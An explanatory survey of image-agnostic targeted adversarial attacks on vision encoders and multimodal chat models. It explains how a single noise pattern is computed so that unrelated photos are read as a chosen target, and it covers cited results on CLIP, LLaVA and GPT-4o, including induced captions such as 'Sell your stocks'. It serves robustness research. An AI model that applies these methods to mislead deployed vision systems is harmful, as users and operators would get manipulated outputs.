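# Image-agnostic targeted attacks: one noise pattern that makes a vision model read unrelated images as a chosen target

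## What does it mean to attack every image with the same noise?

An image-agnostic targeted attack adds one fixed, faint noise pattern to many unrelated photographs so that a vision model represents them as something the attacker picked beforehand. For example, an attacker could compute a pattern for "cat" once and add it to photographs of a street, a plate of food and a landscape. A person would still recognize each scene, though it might look a little grainy. Where the attack works, the model describes a cat all three times. In *Make Anything Match Your Target*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a pattern that produced "cat" from a commercial chat model on images with very different backgrounds, including one not used to compute the pattern. A rival method they tested, which fits its pattern to a single photograph, produced the cat on that photograph but failed on the other one.

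### From pixels to embeddings

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers (for red, green and blue) that usually run from 0 to 255. An image encoder is the part of a vision model that turns this grid into a list of numbers, the embedding, which the other components use. After training, images with similar content get similar embeddings, even if their pixels have little in common. The encoders released with *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, have a typical design. At the basic setting, the encoder takes a 256 by 256 pixel image, cuts it into 256 square patches, computes a vector for each patch and pools those vectors into one embedding for the whole picture.

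Much of the research on these attacks uses CLIP, a 2021 model that pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Its developers trained both encoders on 400 million captioned images from the web. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) explains that this training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings, so a photograph of a cat lies near the phrase "a photo of a cat" in the space that images and text share.

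The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for embeddings that point the same way, 0 for embeddings at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum of products is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. The same arithmetic applies to real embeddings, which have far more entries.

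A classifier can work directly from this measure. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) gives the rule for CLIP: embed the image $x$ with the image encoder $E_I$, embed every candidate label $y_k$ with the text encoder $E_T$, and return the label with the highest similarity,

$$F(x)=\arg\max_{y_k}\ \cos\big(E_I(x),\,E_T(y_k)\big).$$

Other classifiers add a small trained component, the classification head, that maps the encoder's embeddings to labels. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) writes such a model as $h(f(x))$, where $f$ is the encoder and $h$ is the head. Image search reverses the comparison by embedding the user's words and ranking the stored images by their similarity to them. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) examines this use of CLIP.

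Multimodal chat models, which answer questions about pictures, usually join an image encoder to a language model. The language model receives only the encoder's output, not the photograph itself. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* that the encoder determines which visual information the language model can use. If noise moves the embedding of a street into the region of cat embeddings, the classifier, the search engine and the chat model can all make errors at once.

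Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) measured this shared dependence in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They computed a single noise pattern on a collection of 64 open CLIP-type encoders and applied it to models outside that collection. Averaged over eight image datasets and nine encoders, the pattern removed 75.6% of the encoders' accuracy on clean images. It also cut the share of searches whose top result was correct, by 65.8% in searches for images and 71.8% in searches for texts. On a standard set of captioned photographs, it lowered the caption scores of two chat models, by 64.1% for BLIP2 and 29.6% for LLaVA. They had optimised the pattern against embeddings alone, without any captioning or question-answering task.

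Some recent models have no separate visual encoder. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that feed almost raw image patches into the language model, whose early layers learn to process images as an encoder would. An attack on such a model would have to act on those layers. But most multimodal models still start from a pretrained encoder, and nearly all the evidence on image-agnostic attacks comes from those models.

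### How large the noise may be

The perturbation, written δ, is the noise pattern itself: one number for every colour value in the image, positive or negative. The attacker adds it to a source image $x$ and gives the model $x+\delta$. The budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any single value:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

Lu and colleagues use a budget of 16/255. It is a fraction because researchers usually rescale pixel values from the 0 to 255 range to lie between 0 and 1, so one step of brightness becomes 1/255. The budget therefore allows a change of up to 16 steps in either direction. A value of 120 may become anything from 104 to 136, while a value of 250 can rise only to 255. The budget limits how far each value can move but not how many can move, so in a 256 by 256 pixel image the attacker may alter all 196,608 red, green and blue values at once.

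Budgets vary by study. Huang and colleagues allowed 12 steps, Lu and colleagues allowed 16, and some attacks use as few as 4. A larger budget makes the attack easier but the noise more noticeable, so success rates at different budgets are not directly comparable.

### Two distinctions

An image-specific perturbation is one that the attacker computes for a single source image. A universal, or image-agnostic, perturbation is one fixed pattern meant to work on any source image. Separately from this, an attack can be untargeted, in which case any error counts as success, or targeted, in which case only the attacker's chosen output counts. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a survey of the early work, define both distinctions in much the same way. Together they give four kinds of attack:

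| | Untargeted: any error counts | Targeted: only the chosen output counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Image-specific: a new pattern for each image** | The street photograph gets its own pattern, and the model must stop reading it as a street. | The street photograph gets its own pattern, and the model must read it as a cat. |
| **Universal: one pattern for all images** | One pattern goes on every photograph, and the model must get most of them wrong. | One pattern goes on every photograph, and the model must read most of them as a cat. |

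Published attacks exist for all four combinations. *VEAttack* (2025) is image-specific and untargeted. It distorts what the encoder computes for one image's patches, so the chat model built on that encoder performs badly. *Robust CLIP* (2024) reports image-specific targeted attacks on LLaVA with a budget of only 4/255. Each of six captions, including "Vaccines are dangerous" and "Sell your stocks", was the target for 25 images, and every attack succeeded when LLaVA used the original CLIP encoder. The *X-Transfer Attacks* pattern that damaged classification, search and captioning was universal and untargeted. The cat pattern is universal and targeted.

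An image-agnostic targeted attack is the hardest of the four kinds because a pattern that achieves it also meets the demands of the other three. If a pattern makes a model read every photograph as a cat, it also makes the model misread any single photograph of a street. An image-specific pattern can exploit something already in the picture, such as a shadow that could become a cat's outline, so it may fail on a photograph without that shadow. Targeting adds to the difficulty because, in a classifier with a thousand labels, an untargeted attacker can succeed with any of the 999 wrong ones, while a targeted attacker needs one in particular. Huang and colleagues likewise call the targeted version inherently more challenging.

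The word "universal" can also describe an attack that works across prompts rather than across images. *VisInject* (2026) uses it for a single image that elicits a target phrase however the user words the question, whereas an image-agnostic perturbation is a single noise pattern that can be added to different photographs.

### Seen images, unseen images and other models

To compute a universal perturbation the attacker normally needs some source images to practise on. These are the seen images. Unseen images are those kept out of the computation, and they are the real test, because a pattern might succeed on its practice images by exploiting their peculiarities. The targeted success rate is the share of perturbed images that the model reads as the target by a stated criterion, and it means little unless one knows which images it covers. Lu and colleagues worked with 20 seen and 30 unseen images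 for each target. On the commercial model GPT-4o, the strongest image-specific method in their comparison succeeded on 93.0% of the images it had been fitted to. When they moved the same patterns to unseen images, the rate fell to 3.3%. (A success here meant that an automatic judge found the model's caption similar enough to its caption of the target picture.)

The other test is whether the pattern works on a different model. Computing a perturbation usually requires access to the model's internals, to see how small changes in the pixels shift the output, and companies do not publish the internals of their commercial systems. The attacker therefore computes the pattern on an open model, called a surrogate, and tries it on the closed one. If it works there, it has transferred. Attackers often use several surrogates at once so that the pattern does not depend on the quirks of any one model.

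Transfer depends on how much the two models have in common. Huang and colleagues say that architecture, training objective and training data all influence it. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) notes that some recent models train their encoder from scratch along with the language model, and in its own experiments such encoders did about as well as pretrained ones for the same total computation. An encoder trained this way inherits no weights from the public encoders that serve as surrogates, which could make transfer harder, although separately trained encoders have often turned out to share weaknesses.

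### The discovery of universal perturbations

By 2016 researchers knew how to make an image classifier mislabel a given photograph with a change too small to notice, but they had to compute a new change for every photograph. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single change that would work on most natural images, and found that one was not hard to build.

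Their procedure accumulates small pushes over a set of images. It starts from a pattern of zeros and goes through the images in turn:

1. Add the current pattern to the next image. If the classifier's label has already changed, move on.
2. If it has not, find the smallest extra push that carries this image over the boundary into some other label.
3. Add that push to the pattern, and cut back any value that now exceeds the budget.

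The procedure stops once the pattern changes the labels of a large enough share of the images in the set. This may take several passes, because a push that helps with one image may undo the effect on an earlier one. The procedure does not look for the smallest pattern that would work, and each push only has to move an image from its present label to any other label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran this on six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They used 10,000 seen images, about ten per class, and a budget of 10 steps out of 255, then tested each pattern on 50,000 unseen images. Their measure was the fooling rate, the share of images whose label changes when the pattern is added. (It counts changes of label, so an image that the classifier had wrong to begin with can count too.)

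| Classifier used to compute the pattern | Fooling rate, seen images | Fooling rate, unseen images | Range on the other five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.1% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 93.8% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 78.5% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 80.8% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

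The seen and unseen columns are almost identical, so the patterns were not merely fitted to the images used to build them. A pattern built for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of more than 30% of the unseen photographs. Patterns were less effective on networks they were not built for, but the one from VGG-19 still changed more than half the labels on each of the other networks.

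On CaffeNet, random noise changed 10% of the labels, while a universal perturbation of the same size changed 85%. (Size here means the length of the whole pattern as a vector, not the largest change to any one value.) More than one universal perturbation can work on the same model. By shuffling the order of the images, the researchers obtained five for GoogLeNet that look alike, but the cosine similarity between any two, taken pixel by pixel, was at most 0.1. They attributed the existence of such patterns partly to regularities in the decision boundaries, the borders between labels.

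Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also drew an arrow from each class to the label that GoogLeNet gave most of its images after perturbation. The arrows formed separate clusters, and most arrows within a cluster pointed to the same label. Images from many unrelated classes were thus given one of a few dominant labels, although the procedure did not target any label. They suggested that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images, which would make perturbed images more likely to land in them.

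In 2025, Huang and colleagues found a similar tendency in a CLIP encoder, a much newer model than the 2016 classifiers. With their untargeted noise added, the encoder labelled 99.2% of the images in CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in a hundred classes, as "ray", the fish. It labelled 87.6% of the images in the ten-class CIFAR-10 as ships, and 76.0% of a set of traffic signs as the warning for ice. The effect was much weaker on ImageNet, where the most common label, "jay", took 18.0%. On a set of scenes, the most common was "cheese factory", at 30.7%. The most common label thus depends heavily on which labels are available, and the attacker doesn't choose it. To get "cat" every time, the attacker needs an objective that moves all the source images toward that label, whereas the 2016 procedure only moved them away from their own labels.

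## How is one perturbation for a chosen class computed?

To make the model assign one chosen label to every source image, the attacker needs a number that measures how far a perturbed image is from that label. The attacker then looks for a single pattern that makes this number small for most images.

### The objective

A classifier gives each label in its list a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual measure of how far an image $x$ is from a target class $t$ is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability $p_t$ that the classifier $f$ gives to the target:

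$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),t)=-\log p_t(x).$$

A probability of 0.01 for "cat" gives a loss of about 4.6, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a probability of 0.99 gives 0.01. In an image-specific attack, the attacker minimises this loss for one source image:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

In a universal attack, the attacker takes $m$ source images and minimises the average of their losses under the same budget:

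$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta),t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

The same δ appears in every term of the sum. Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, call this the only technical difference between universal and image-specific perturbations.

The average loss can be low even if the attack fails on some images, and lowering it does not always add successes. Once the classifier gives the target "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a photograph, the attack has succeeded there. Raising the probability to 0.99 lowers the loss without adding a success, and the change may hurt another photograph that is not yet classified as the target. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (Metzen, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) dealt with a similar conflict inside single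 images. It attacked a model that labels every pixel of a street scene, so each pixel had its own target, and a change that helped one pixel could hurt another. The paper's method set the loss to zero for any pixel that already had its target label with a confidence above 75%.

In a targeted attack on a classifier, the waste is limited because the gradient of the loss shrinks as the target class's probability nears 1. The problem is worse in untargeted attacks, where the attacker maximises the loss on the true label. That loss has no upper limit, so a single image can dominate the average. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) describes the usual fix, which is capping each image's loss.

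### The loop

The attacker uses the gradient to lower the loss. For each colour value in the image, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. A backward pass through the network computes all these rates at once, so the attacker needs the model's internals. Raising a value in δ raises the same value in the perturbed image, so the gradient for the image is also the gradient for the pattern.

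The attacker starts from a pattern of zeros, or from random noise, and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of source images and add the current pattern to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each perturbed image.
3. Average the gradients over the batch.
4. Move every value of the pattern by a small fixed step, up or down, in the direction that lowers the average loss.
5. Cut back any value that now exceeds the budget.

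In symbols, with step size α, one round is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(f(x_i+\delta),t)\right)\right).$$

This is a form of projected gradient descent, where "projected" refers to the cut in the last step. The sign function discards the size of each entry in the average gradient, so every value with a nonzero entry moves by the full step. Because the budget limits each value separately, moving them all by the full step lowers the loss the most, as long as the loss is roughly linear over such a short distance.

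Metzen and colleagues used this update in 2017 and averaged over all their training images in every round. This takes a lot of computation when there are many images, and a pattern usually needs many training images to work on unseen ones. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) therefore describes a version that samples a new subset of the images each round.

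Park and colleagues tried a grid of step sizes, batch sizes and numbers of passes through the images, and found that the exact settings mattered little if the initial step size was reasonable and the loop ran long enough. They settled on batches of 128 or 256 images and at most 100 passes. About five passes were enough when the loop used the entire training set. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* uses 5,000 rounds with batches of 64, on photographs from a different dataset than the victim's. It also randomly rotates, shifts, rescales and partly covers the perturbed images before computing each gradient, so that the pattern does not depend on exact positions.

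### One update by hand

Suppose an image has three pixels with one value each, and the batch holds two images, A and B. The gradients below are for the target score, which the attacker wants to raise, so the step follows their sign. The formula above has a minus sign because its step lowers a loss. Each entry is the change in the score when that pixel gets one step brighter.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
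|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for image A | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient for image B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Sign of the average | + | + | + |
| Pattern after a step of 2/255 from zero | +2/255 | +2/255 | +2/255 |

Brightening the first and third pixels moves both images toward the target class. Brightening the second moves A away from the target class and B toward it. The effect on B is larger, so the average is positive and the pattern brightens that pixel in both images.

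The shared pattern raises A's score by only 2×3 − 2×2 + 2×1 = 4, whereas a pattern computed for A alone would have darkened the second pixel and raised the score by 12. B's score rises by 14, as much as it would have with its own pattern. If the shared pattern had darkened the second pixel, A's score would have risen by 12 but B's would have fallen by 2, for an average gain of 5 instead of 9.

With a budget of 16/255, the clip changes nothing in this first round, but it will in later ones. If the first value has reached 15/255 and the next step would take it to 17/255, the clip limits it to 16/255. From then on, further progress has to come from the other pixels.

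### Why the average keeps what the images agree on

In a real batch, part of each gradient is specific to its image. These parts vary in direction from image to image, so they tend to cancel when averaged. If they were independent, averaging over 100 images would shrink them to about a tenth of their size, while a component shared by all the images would keep its full strength. The sign step complicates this a little, because a pixel moves just as far when the gradients barely favor one direction as when they all point the same way. But a direction that is barely favored is likely to change from batch to batch, so such a pixel goes back and forth while the others move steadily toward the limit.

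Park and colleagues found that perturbations hold less useful information about the classes when more images share them. They took photographs in ten broad classes, such as birds, dogs and trucks, perturbed each one toward a randomly chosen class, relabelled it as that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. Since the new labels had nothing to do with the visible contents, the classifier could only learn from the perturbations, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs measured how much useful information they held. Accuracy was 74.5% with patterns computed for single images, 34.3% with patterns shared by 16 images and 19.1% with patterns shared by 256, compared with 10% for guessing.

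Sharing a pattern between images lowered accuracy more than halving the pattern's size did. When the researchers made single-image patterns at half size, accuracy was 76.6%, slightly higher than at full size. Full-size patterns shared by just two images gave 57.1%. This fits the cancellation in the worked example and counts against the simpler explanation that a shared pattern divides its budget, leaving each image with a weaker perturbation of its own.

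Park and colleagues report that, at the budgets they used, image-specific perturbations succeeded on all the training images, but universal ones succeeded on only a fraction of them. That fraction can still be large. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect of targeted universal patterns on seven classifiers before applying a defence. They excluded images already in the target class, which would have inflated the success rate.

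| Images the classifier was trained on | Classifier | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 71.4% |
| ImageNet | VGG19 | 70.1% |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 58.4% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | ShuffleNetV2 | 84.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | ResNet50 | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 93.3% |
| ASL Alphabet (hand signs) | MobileNet | 99.7% |

### Networks that output the pattern

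The simplest way to find a pattern is to update its pixels directly. In 2017, two groups instead trained a second neural network to produce it.

In *UPSET and ANGRI*, Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues (2017) built a network, UPSET, that takes only the name of a target class and outputs one pattern for that class. For a ten-class dataset, a single trained network supplies ten universal patterns. Its training loss is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy for the target and a penalty on the squared size of the pattern. The size of the noise therefore depends on the training, with no fixed budget, which makes UPSET's success rates hard to compare with those of attacks that have one.

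On four classifiers for CIFAR-10, UPSET reached targeted success rates of 90% to 97% when tested on the classifier it had trained against. On three classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rates were 56% to 73%. The digits 0 and 1 were especially hard targets. As the researchers raised the penalty on perturbation size, the network stopped producing patterns for those two and limited its perturbations to target digits where it could succeed.

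The patterns carried over unevenly to other classifiers. One trained against a plain convolutional network succeeded on only 5% of images with a ResNet-type classifier, which has shortcut connections between layers. Patterns trained against the ResNet-type classifier succeeded on 40% to 64% of images with plain networks. Training against two classifiers at once usually helped. On one plain network, patterns trained against two other classifiers separately succeeded on 61% and 39% of images, and patterns trained against both together succeeded on 79%.

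*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) describes the other design, in which a generator network transforms a fixed block of random values into a pattern. If the pattern's largest value exceeds the budget, the method scales the whole pattern down. It then adds the pattern to a set of photographs, passes them through the classifier and uses the loss to adjust the generator's weights. Because the input block never changes, the trained generator yields one pattern. The objective is nearly the same as in the loop above (this method uses the logarithm of the cross-entropy), but the attacker searches over the generator's weights instead of pixel values.

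Poursaeed and colleagues described their results as the first effective targeted universal perturbations on ImageNet. With pixel changes limited to 10 steps out of 255, the patterns made the classifier Inception-v3 return the target on 52.0% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, averaged over ten randomly drawn target classes. The rate was higher for some classes, such as "soccer ball" at 74.1%.

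In the same work, the researchers also trained generators that take the source image as input and produce a new pattern for each image. Because the model and budget were the same, the comparison gives a fairly clean measure of how much effectiveness an attack loses by using one pattern for all images.

| Target | One pattern for all images | A new pattern for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Knot | 63.6% | 95.0% |
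| Teapot | 62.2% | 90.6% |
| Average over ten random classes | 52.0% | 89.1% |

### Pushing one image at a time

Two later methods add a target class to the procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which goes through the images one at a time and adds up small perturbations. Neither method averages gradients over a batch.

*Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019) builds the pattern by going through a set of images one at a time. If the current pattern already makes the classifier assign an image to the target class, the method skips that image. Otherwise, it takes one step along the image's gradient toward the target. It keeps the step only if this brings the image into the target class, then shrinks the pattern if it has become too large. The method stops when the classifier assigns every image in the set to the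 target class, or after a fixed number of passes (five for ImageNet).

They limited the length of the pattern as a whole instead of its largest value, and expressed it as a percentage of the average length of an image. For ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, 8% corresponds to a typical change of about 10 steps out of 255 per value, and 6% to about 8 steps. They used 40,000 seen images and tested on 10,000 unseen ones:

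| Target | Classifier | Unseen images, size 6% | Unseen images, size 8% | Seen images, size 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | VGG-16 | 57.6% | 80.6% | 81.6% |
| Golf ball | ResNet-50 | 66.5% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Broccoli | VGG-16 | 29.0% | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| Broccoli | ResNet-50 | 46.6% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| Stone wall | VGG-16 | 46.7% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| Stone wall | ResNet-50 | 74.4% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

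Random patterns of the same size produced the target on less than 1% of images. Success rates are almost the same for seen and unseen images, as they were for the untargeted patterns of 2016. The choice of target affects the success rate much more. At the smaller size, "broccoli" succeeded about half as often as "golf ball" on VGG-16.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information*, stay closer to the 2016 procedure. Their method also looks for the smallest push that moves an image over a decision boundary, but always uses the boundary of the target class. Cutting the pattern back to the budget after every 100 images gave a success rate of 97.61% for the target "frog" on CIFAR-10. Doing so only once, after all 3,000 images, gave 92.66% in little more than half the time. The researchers note that the method is greedy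 and is not guaranteed to find the best pattern. With a very small budget, its success rate fluctuated far below the desired level.

They also varied the number of seen images. On CIFAR-10, patterns computed from 100 images succeeded on 69.37% of unseen images, those from 1,000 on 98.67%, and those from 9,000 on 99.94%. This test left out the cut to the budget, so the noise could grow freely and the rates are higher than a budgeted attack would reach. The trend is still informative, and it shows that most of the benefit came from the first few hundred images.

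### The need for a list of labels

All these methods need a classifier with a fixed list of labels, because $p_t$ is the share of its confidence that the classifier assigns to the target label. The list also affects the result. Hirano and Takemoto attribute their lower rates on ImageNet partly to its thousand classes, against ten in CIFAR-10. The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, since Sun and colleagues found that the attack did better on Caltech101, with 101 classes, than on EuroSAT, with ten. Similar labels can also take probability from the target. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* aimed a pattern at "hen" on ImageNet classifiers, whose labels also include "rooster" and "partridge". With a large budget of 32 steps, "hen" was the top label on about 67% of images on average, but it was among the top five on about 95%.

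An image encoder on its own has no list of classes, and its embedding contains no class probabilities. The attacker can supply the labels instead. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* does this by training the pattern to favour the target label over all the others when CLIP compares images with texts. This requires the attacker to know the victim's complete label list, which is reasonable for a traffic-sign classifier but makes little sense for a chat model that can describe a picture in any words. A class label also cannot specify a particular photograph or a scene that is not on the list. For such targets, the attacker has to drop the class probability and compare embeddings directly.

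## How can the target be a picture or a phrase?

To aim at a picture, the attacker first runs it through the image encoder and records its embedding. The task is then to find noise that gives other photographs nearly the same embedding. With $f$ for the encoder, $x_t$ for the target image and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ for the source images, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}D\big(f(x_i+\delta),\,f(x_t)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_j|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon .$$

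The distance $D$ between two embeddings replaces the cross-entropy loss, and the rest of the computation is the same as for a target class. Lu and colleagues use an objective of this form and average it over several encoders.

Attackers commonly set $D$ to either 1 minus the cosine similarity or the mean squared difference between the two lists. If both embeddings have length 1, both choices have the same minimum, because $\lVert a-b\rVert^2=2-2\cos(a,b)$. For example, a cosine of 0.9 gives a squared distance of 0.2.

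The target can be a picture of a particular street corner or a company logo. The attacker doesn't have to label or describe it, or find out which labels the victim model uses.

The objective can also affect any system built on the encoder. If the match were exact, any component $h$ that receives only the embedding would give the same output for the perturbed image and the target image, $h(f(x+\delta))=h(f(x_t))$. In practice the match is only partial, so the outcome depends on how $h$ responds to the remaining difference. Many chat models also use the encoder's separate vectors for image patches, which may still differ when the pooled embeddings are close.

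### One source image at a time

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, used the simplest version, with one source image and one target image. They computed the target's embedding once, then adjusted the source image over 50 rounds to bring its embedding closer to the target's. In one example, this made the open chat model Granite-Vision describe a photograph of a military tank as an ambulance.

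The gradient only has to pass through the encoder, which holds between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models tested. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the whole model had still not succeeded after more than 20 minutes.

The main test paired 1,000 photographs with randomly chosen targets, so the noise might have to make the victim model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. A separate language model judged whether the victim model's description of the perturbed image matched the target.

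| Model | Targeted, about 13 steps | Targeted, about 26 steps | Targeted, about 51 steps | Untargeted, about 13 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 47.1% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 27.7% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 20.9% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

A larger noise budget made a big difference only on Qwen2.5-VL, so something besides the size of the noise limited the attack on the other models. In the most extreme case, Phi-3.5-Vision, noise changed the model's descriptions of 93% of images but almost never produced the target. Zini and colleagues leave the reason open. Access to the encoder was enough to disrupt all four models, but not to control any of them reliably.

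Each new photograph requires its own 50 rounds, whereas a universal pattern is computed only once per target. A trained network can remove the per-target computation as well.

### A decoder that turns any picture into noise

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, trained a network to produce the noise for any target picture in a single pass. The network is a decoder: it takes an embedding and outputs a pattern the size of an image. One round of training works like this:

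1. Draw a batch of images from the web. Each of them serves as a target.
2. Run them through a CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed, to get an embedding of 512 numbers for each.
3. Pass each embedding to the decoder, which outputs one noise pattern for that target.
4. Copy the patterns and the images five times. Keep the patterns in order but shuffle the images within each copy, so that every pattern meets several photographs unrelated to its target.
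5. Add the patterns to the shuffled photographs and run the results through the encoder.
6. Compare the new embeddings with those of the targets, and adjust the decoder's weights to improve the match.

The decoder's only input is the target's embedding, so it cannot fit the noise to the source image. For a given target it outputs the same pattern every time, which makes the attack image-agnostic by design. The UPSET network of 2017 also produced universal patterns on demand, but its input was the name of one of ten classes, whereas an embedding can represent any picture. Unlike both, the generator in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) takes in the source image and tailors the noise so that the image's features match those of a "threat image".

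The comparison in the last step uses a contrastive loss. Let $z_i$ be the embedding of target $i$ and $z'_i$ the embedding of a photograph carrying the noise for that target, both scaled to length 1. For a batch of $n$ targets, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z'_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau)} .$$

The loss falls when each target is closer to the photograph carrying its own noise than to the photographs carrying noise for other targets. Noise that moves every photograph toward an average picture, moderately close to all the targets, doesn't lower the loss, because it raises the fraction's denominator along with its numerator. A plain distance would partly reward such noise.

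The temperature τ sets how much a small lead in similarity affects the loss. Suppose a cat target has a similarity of 0.5 to the photograph with cat noise, and 0.3 and 0.2 to photographs with noise for a bridge and a pizza. At a temperature of 1, the fraction is 0.39 and the loss is 0.94, although the right photograph is clearly ahead. At 0.07, the fraction is 0.93 and the loss is 0.07, so almost all the loss that remains in training comes from photographs nearly as similar to the target as the right one, such as one with noise for a second cat in the batch. Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps.

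Training ran for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, but the method ignores the captions. Each step used 600 images on each of three graphics processors, for a total of about 936 million targets, or more than two passes through the collection. The noise budget was 16/255.

The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder for 20 passes on a smaller dataset. In some versions they added two auxiliary surrogates, both image models trained on ImageNet, so the noise had to work on three encoders at once. Decoders that skipped the long first stage did much worse.

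For the main test, Zhang and colleagues took targets from MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs, and added the noise to photographs from ImageNet. They then used each perturbed photograph to search for the target's captions, and the captions to search for the perturbed photograph. In each direction, they measured how often the right item appeared in the first one, five and ten results. Mean recall is the average of these six percentages. The decoder was trained on a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder, which is not among the victims below.

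| CLIP encoder attacked | Best rival method | AnyAttack, one surrogate | AnyAttack with auxiliary surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.9 | 26.2 | 35.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 33.7 |
| ViT-L/14, larger images | 14.6 | 15.2 | 33.2 |

Most of the lead comes from the auxiliary surrogates. With a single surrogate, AnyAttack was 5.3 points ahead of the best rival on the smallest encoder and less than one point ahead when the victim used larger images. On a task in which a model judges whether a sentence fits a picture, AnyAttack succeeded on 44.8% of pairs with the auxiliary surrogates and 17.5% without them, compared with 24.8% for the best rival. Still, AnyAttack matched or beat the rivals at retrieval even though it ignores the source image and they fit their noise to each one.

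Mean recall also averages easy and hard tests together. On ViT-B/16, a caption of the target came first for 14.8% of the perturbed photographs and was among the first ten for 48.0%. The effect on written captions varied between models. On CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions, AnyAttack scored 20.3 on the chat model InstructBLIP, compared with 11.8 for the best rival, but only 13.0 on BLIP, compared with 12.4. These victim models all date from 2021 to 2023, and other researchers have since retested the method on commercial models.

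The scores are averages over many targets and give little information about how the success of one fixed pattern varies between photographs, which matters most for a universal attack.

### A phrase and its competitors

CLIP-type models place images and texts in the same space, so a phrase can take the place of the target picture. If $f_I$ is the image encoder, $f_T$ the text encoder and $t$ the phrase, the attacker looks for the noise that maximises the average of

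$$\cos\big(f_I(x+\delta),\,f_T(t)\big)$$

over the source images.

This simple version transfers badly with a single surrogate, partly because noise that matches "hen" may match similar labels just as well. UnivIntruder, the method from *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, therefore adds contrasting phrases, the names of the classes the attacker does not want.

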